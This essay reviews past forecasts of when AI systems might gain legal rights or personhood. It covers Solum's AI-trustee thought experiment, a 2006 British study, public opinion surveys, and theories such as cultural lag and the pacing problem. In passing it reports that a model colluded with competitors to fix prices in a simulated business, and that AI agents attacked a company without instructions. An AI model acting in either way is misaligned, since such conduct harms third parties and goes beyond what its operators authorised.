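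Freitas, a California lawyer, did much better on the law. He noticed that supermarket computers were already making simple contracts by ordering stock from warehouse computers, fourteen years before the uniform act on the subject. He expected courts to have to decide whether an author must be human, but he thought this would happen soon, and the main American rulings came in 2023 and 2025. He also suggested that courts presume a computer knew whatever other machines of its generation would have known. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies contains a similar presumption about what an AI agent can work out.

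Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's courts, wrote in 1988 that there was a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They were too optimistic about the technology, expecting computers made from living bacteria in the early 1990s. To explain how the law would change, they borrowed a theory of how groups had won rights in the past. In this theory, people first come to see the group as rational, and an ideology then justifies the change. Institutions shift, supporters organise, lawyers take up the cause, representation becomes routine, and finally the government speaks for the group.

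The DABUS campaign shows how poorly machines fit that pattern. DABUS had skilled lawyers in many countries before most people had any view of it as a rational being, but those lawyers worked for its owner and said DABUS had no rights.

Science fiction influenced many of these forecasts. Lehman-Wilzig defended using it, arguing that nobody can tell in advance what is impossible and what is merely fantastic. Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, argues against it, saying that fiction is no better than anything else at estimating what engineers will build. The record supports Bertolini. Fiction prepared lawyers for robots with bodies, personalities and grievances, but the systems that now cause problems for courts are chatbots, trading programs and teams of software agents. Scholars still often refer to science fiction. Harris searched 270 academic publications on the moral consideration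 of artificial entities and found the words "science fiction" in 37% of them and Asimov's name in 26%.

### An AI system as trustee

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, avoided dates and described conditions instead. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, began by conceding that no program of the time could justify serious judicial inquiry into its personhood. He then asked what a court should do if someone named an AI system as a trustee, the person who holds and manages property for another's benefit. He imagined three stages:

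1. A program invests the money and pays the beneficiaries, while a human trustee makes the final decisions and checks the results.
2. The program invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts require the trustee to follow its advice. One human signs the papers for thousands of trusts.
3. Somebody leaves out the human, to save the fee or because human trustees occasionally embezzle.

One objection Solum considered to the third stage was that an AI system could not take responsibility, because a careless trustee must repay the loss and a program owns nothing. He answered that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Criminal punishment was harder to address. A program that can't steal needs no deterrent, but it is difficult to see how it could deserve punishment or what others would learn from seeing it punished. In a footnote, he added that a sufficiently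 intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information it had gathered from other AI systems. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in a simulated business when it fixed prices with its competitors.

The other objection was that a program would lack judgment. Solum borrowed the example of a trust that must invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution, a sensible trustee would stop buying, but a program might continue because the bonds were cheap. A trustee may also have to be fair between a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit later, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. A clever settlor could write the trust so that these problems seldom arose. But the law doesn't license trustees for simple trusts only, so Solum concluded that at least some AI systems would have to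 be fit for any trust before the law could allow AI trustees at all.

His first stage has arrived. Since about 2008, automated investment services have chosen and adjusted portfolios for millions of customers. The third stage has not arrived, although AI systems are now much closer to the ability it requires. For example, a current language model given news of a revolution would probably stop buying the bonds.

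Solum's test has held up less well. He thought a machine would need the same grasp of novelty and fairness to pass Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell it from a human. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That result is no reason to trust the model with an estate for thirty years. However, Solum had in mind a questioner who could ask about anything and keep probing, and five minutes leaves little time for that.

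Delaware's proposed AI-run company comes closest to his third stage. The company would hold the property and the AI system would manage it, an arrangement he mentioned only as a comparison. Delaware's draft does not adopt his answer about insurance, because it leaves insurance optional.

### The British study of 2006

In December 2006, newspapers reported that the British government expected robots to have rights. The source was a paper by the consultancy Outsights and the polling firm Ipsos MORI, one of 270 that the government's science office had commissioned on the next 50 years. The paper, which Winfield (2007) described in *The Rights of Robot* as a little over 700 words long, gave calls for robot rights one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of 21 to 50 years or more.

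The paper's wording was conditional. "If granted full rights", robots would owe taxes and military service, and states would owe them income support, housing and perhaps "robo-healthcare", according to The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* (2006). Beard's *Will robots have inalienable rights?* (2006) reported that the researchers stressed this was "not a prediction". InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* nevertheless stated that robots would have the same rights as people in about 50 years.

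Nobody can call the study wrong yet, because its period, counted from 2006, doesn't start until 2027 and runs to 2056 and beyond. SCL's *Autonomous Robots and the Law* makes a better criticism, that the study digressed into pensions for robots and neglected civil and criminal liability for what autonomous machines do. That criticism has held up, because legislators and courts have since spent far more effort on liability than on benefits for robots.

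Alan Winfield, a roboticist, made a firmer forecast than the study did. He called the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years so low "as to be negligible", because robots were only about as intelligent as insects. The law has barely changed since, so his forecast has been right so far, but this reason for it has weakened. He thought rights might become conceivable for sentient robots that could discuss art, philosophy and mathematics with people. Less than twenty years later, software can hold such discussions, though nobody has shown that it is sentient. His second reason has held up much better. He expected emancipation to be slow even for machines that could argue their own case, because human rights are still far from universal after two centuries.

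| Forecast | On the technology | On the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lehman-Wilzig, 1981 | Overrated existing machines | Wrong about the order of the categories |
| Freitas, 1985 | Decades too early on household robots | Right about contracts between computers; too early on authorship |
| McNally and Inayatullah, 1988 | Too early | No robot rights so far; their period ends in 2038 |
| Solum, 1992 | No dates; the doubts about novelty have weakened | No AI trustee so far |
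| British study, 2006 | Made AI a condition and gave no date for it | Its period starts in 2027 |
| Winfield, 2007 | Too pessimistic about conversation | Right so far |

The optimists of the 1980s expected AI to progress faster in the short run than it did. The prediction that machines would gain rights once they could talk and reason was also wrong, and that mistake about law matters more now because better technology won't correct it.

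The word "rights" also makes several of these forecasts hard to score. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask question writers to define in advance what counts as a yes. A question on whether any country would make a robot a citizen might have resolved as yes in October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for the robot Sophia, although Sophia gained no rights. A question about "legal personhood for AI" could also resolve as yes if Delaware passes its bill, even though the legal person would be the company. A useful question would name the right and exclude substitutes. One example is whether any national or state legislature will enact, by the end of 2036, a statute under which an AI system can own property in its own name, with no human or company as owner or member behind it. None of the laws or bills in Argentina, Delaware or Europe would count.

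### What the public would grant

Opinion surveys are another way to predict when legal status will come, because legislators answer to voters. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, about 11 rights that future machines might have. Respondents rated each right from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). On average, they opposed ten of the rights, most strongly the right to hold assets and the right to life, and supported only protection from cruel treatment. The right to sue and be sued scored −0.83.

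Their one exception, owning assets, is also the right that requires no skill from its holder. Companies own assets every day, and some scholars recommend letting AI systems do so for safety reasons, yet it was one of the two ideas people liked least.

The researchers then showed each person one of four short sets of cards and asked about the 11 rights again. Cards about companies, rivers and other non-human legal persons had the largest effect, raising support by 0.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Cards about women, slaves and children, who have had fewer rights than other people, raised it by only 0.13. About one in six of those who had been opposed overall moved to at least mild support.

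Some of that change may not be real. Everyone read cards that leaned towards a flexible view of personhood, and no group read neutral ones, so people may partly have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The difference between the sets of cards is more trustworthy, as is another comparison, in which some participants read about "fully autonomous" machines and others just about robots or AI programs. Describing the machines as fully autonomous made people more favourable, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. Learning that a river can be a legal person therefore seems to have changed people's views more than learning that a machine could act alone.

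A smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to match the American population by age, gender and region, produced much the same ranking of the rights.

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults in 2021 about AI that could feel pleasure and pain. About a third would grant it personhood, or standing to sue, in at least some cases. That was the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people not yet born.

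Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues examined whether support had grown as AI improved by asking similar samples of Americans the same questions in 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The surveys had 3,500 respondents altogether. Moral concern for AI rose, and by 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Opposition to building such systems also rose, and 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks a machine might suffer has reason both to protect it and to avoid making it.

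A 2025 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, had similar results. More people supported welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and both groups were divided over AI rights. So concern has probably grown with capability, while only a minority supports personhood. All these questions about sentient AI also ask people to assume that AI is sentient, which is the fact most in dispute.

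Public opinion does not bind judges. Courts refused to recognize DABUS as an inventor or chimpanzees as legal persons because of statutes and precedents that would still apply if public opinion changed. Tennessee's vote of 93 to 2 is a better guide to how legislators will act than any poll.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

The most popular explanation for the timing of legal status is that law is slow. The American sociologist William Ogburn made this idea precise in 1922 with his theory of cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Factories injured growing numbers of American workers from about 1870, but states did not widely adopt laws to compensate them until the 1910s.

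Ogburn later wrote that a claim of lag must show that two connected things once fitted each other, that one changed earlier or further than the other, and that the fit became worse as a result. European product liability meets these conditions. The 1985 rules suited goods that stayed as the factory made them. Software then changed what products could do after they were sold, and victims found it harder to prove their claims until the new directive.

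Britain's 1988 copyright rule for computer-generated works doesn't fit the prediction that law lags behind technology, because the rule came first. Ogburn allowed that law or ideas may sometimes change before technology does. But if "lag" also covers those cases, it only describes a mismatch and no longer predicts which will change later.

The "pacing problem", a term the law professor Gary Marchant helped to popularise around 2011, is the stronger claim that the gap between technology and law grows, because technology speeds up while legislatures, regulators and courts keep their old pace or slow down. Ryan Calo has described a version of it among scholars, who spent two decades working out the law of the internet while the institutions that built the internet moved on to robotics and AI.

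A little arithmetic shows what the claim requires. If some measure of ability doubles every T years and a law takes L years to make, then the ability grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

while legislators are at work. With L at four years and T at one, the factor is 16. If both numbers stay the same, the next law will also be 16 times out of date, which is bad but no worse than before. The relative gap widens only if technology doubles faster or lawmaking takes longer.

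Even a factor of 16 does no harm to a rule that doesn't depend on ability level. The pacing problem arises mainly when lawmakers write a description of the technology into the rule. Singapore's judges did this in *Quoine* by tying their test of knowledge to programs that do only what a programmer wrote. Within a few years, AI agents no longer fitted that description. The theory doesn't explain California's suit against OpenAI, which came quickly and relied on old doctrines.

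Courts treated autopilots similarly. Freitas describes two American cases, from 1975 and 1981, in which judges treated a pilot's failure to use the autopilot, or a switch to manual control in a crisis, as possible evidence of negligence. Autopilots had become good enough to change what counted as careful flying. The judges applied this new standard without a statute and without giving the autopilot any legal status.

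### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why acting sooner isn't a simple solution. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on electronic persons illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Its definition of a smart robot soon applied to the wrong machines, but fortunately members had asked only for a study.

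The American rules on electronic agents are harder to reconcile with Collingridge, since the basic rule from 1999 still works for language models. It has lasted because it determines who is bound by a deal, regardless of how the program reaches it. Early ignorance about a technology does the most damage to rules that depend on predicting how it will develop.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Delaware's supervised trial follows this advice, as does Tony Rost's proposal to give exclusion laws an expiry date. The exclusion laws that states have passed have no expiry date, but they are still easy to correct because nobody has built a business that depends on them.

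### Machines that seem human

Lag and pace concern timing, but they don't explain why Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a chatbot with a humanlike face, in a year when far more capable machines were driving cars. Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, named the error behind such choices the android fallacy. Chesterman summarises it as the temptation to attribute moral agency to any system that behaves socially. Richards and Smart wanted lawmakers to look at what a robot does, however human it seems.

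The tendency to credit machines with understanding is old and does not depend on the machine being convincing. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a program that played a therapist by rephrasing what they typed, often believed that it understood them, even after someone had explained how it worked. The Christian Science Monitor's *When robots roam the earth* (2007) raised the possibility that Congress might pass a "Robot Civil Rights Act of 2037". The article's condition was that robots be nearly indistinguishable from, say, a child, and it did not require them to have any particular ability.

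The android fallacy explains Sophia's citizenship very well, but it doesn't explain Argentina's automated companies, because a company that does business through algorithms has no face and its supporters want it for commerce. The survey by Lima and colleagues also suggests that the fallacy has limits. They asked half of their participants about robots, which have bodies, and half about AI programs, which don't, and the difference had no measurable effect on support for rights. However, they used only words, and seeing a moving face might have changed the participants' answers.

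Human likeness can also prompt lawmakers to restrict a machine's legal status. Ohio's bill would ban marriage to an AI system because some people have grown attached to chatbots, a response to the same social behaviour that charmed the audience in Riyadh. Alexander and colleagues predict that the classification of AI systems as objects will come under more strain when people want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free. They also expect different places to respond differently, creating conflicts between their laws. Such conflicts have begun, as one state is drafting a law for AI managers while another considers a bill that would void their appointment.

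### Who asks for the status

McNally and Inayatullah predicted that robots would gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system. Stated without the Marxist vocabulary, their view is that legal status follows the interests of the people who ask for it. They added that the change would most likely come in a crisis, when legal unpredictability threatened the system.

Delaware hoped to earn fees from its project, and that interest explains the project better than any theory about technology does. Interests also explain the many publicity stunts, in which a fund, a ward or a government gave a machine a title because that was the easiest way to get attention.

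The theory that legal status follows interests is less successful at predicting who will get what they ask for. Stephen Thaler had a clear interest in the DABUS applications and pursued them for years, but nearly every authority refused to name his machine as the inventor because patent statutes did not allow it. Interests also explain little about the exclusion laws, apart from the farming lobby's part in Idaho's. No industry profits when Tennessee excludes AI from the definition of "person", and several sponsors gave religious reasons. If religious conviction or the hope of votes counts as an interest, then every law serves somebody's interest and no law could disprove the theory.

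McNally and Inayatullah's forecast about a crisis has had one small test. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without anyone's instructions, which is close to the legal unpredictability they had in mind. California responded by suing the company that ran the agents, and nobody in authority suggested giving the agents legal status so that they could be held responsible themselves. This first reaction went against the forecast, although one incident is not the breakdown they described.

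### Few cases, and mostly odd ones

Counting early and late cases is not a reliable way to decide between these explanations, because the known cases are a poor sample. Many of them are also not independent. The DABUS decisions and the exclusion bills are closer to two independent cases than to twenty, since the DABUS decisions, though made in more than a dozen places, all involved one applicant and one machine, and several of the bills share a list copied from Utah's.

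Strange events also get more attention than dull ones. Suppose that lawmakers and officials take 100 decisions about machines, ten bizarre and 90 routine. If a researcher is likely to hear of 90% of the bizarre ones and 10% of the routine ones, the resulting list will contain nine of each. Bizarre decisions will then seem to make up half of the total when they are a tenth of it. Freitas's article already contained an example. A judge in a copyright dispute over a television series had held that robots count like human beings when they are characters in a story. Freitas suggested that this might be the first time robots had "ever been legally equated with human beings", although the case was about copying fiction.

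The bias probably makes legal recognition seem to come earlier, relative to AI capability, than it does. Giving a title to a machine that can't use it makes international news. When the law fails to provide for something machines can already do, there is often nothing to report, because nobody applies for a status that doesn't exist. For example, a company whose AI system devised a molecule can name an employee as the inventor on the patent form, and no one outside the company will count the case.
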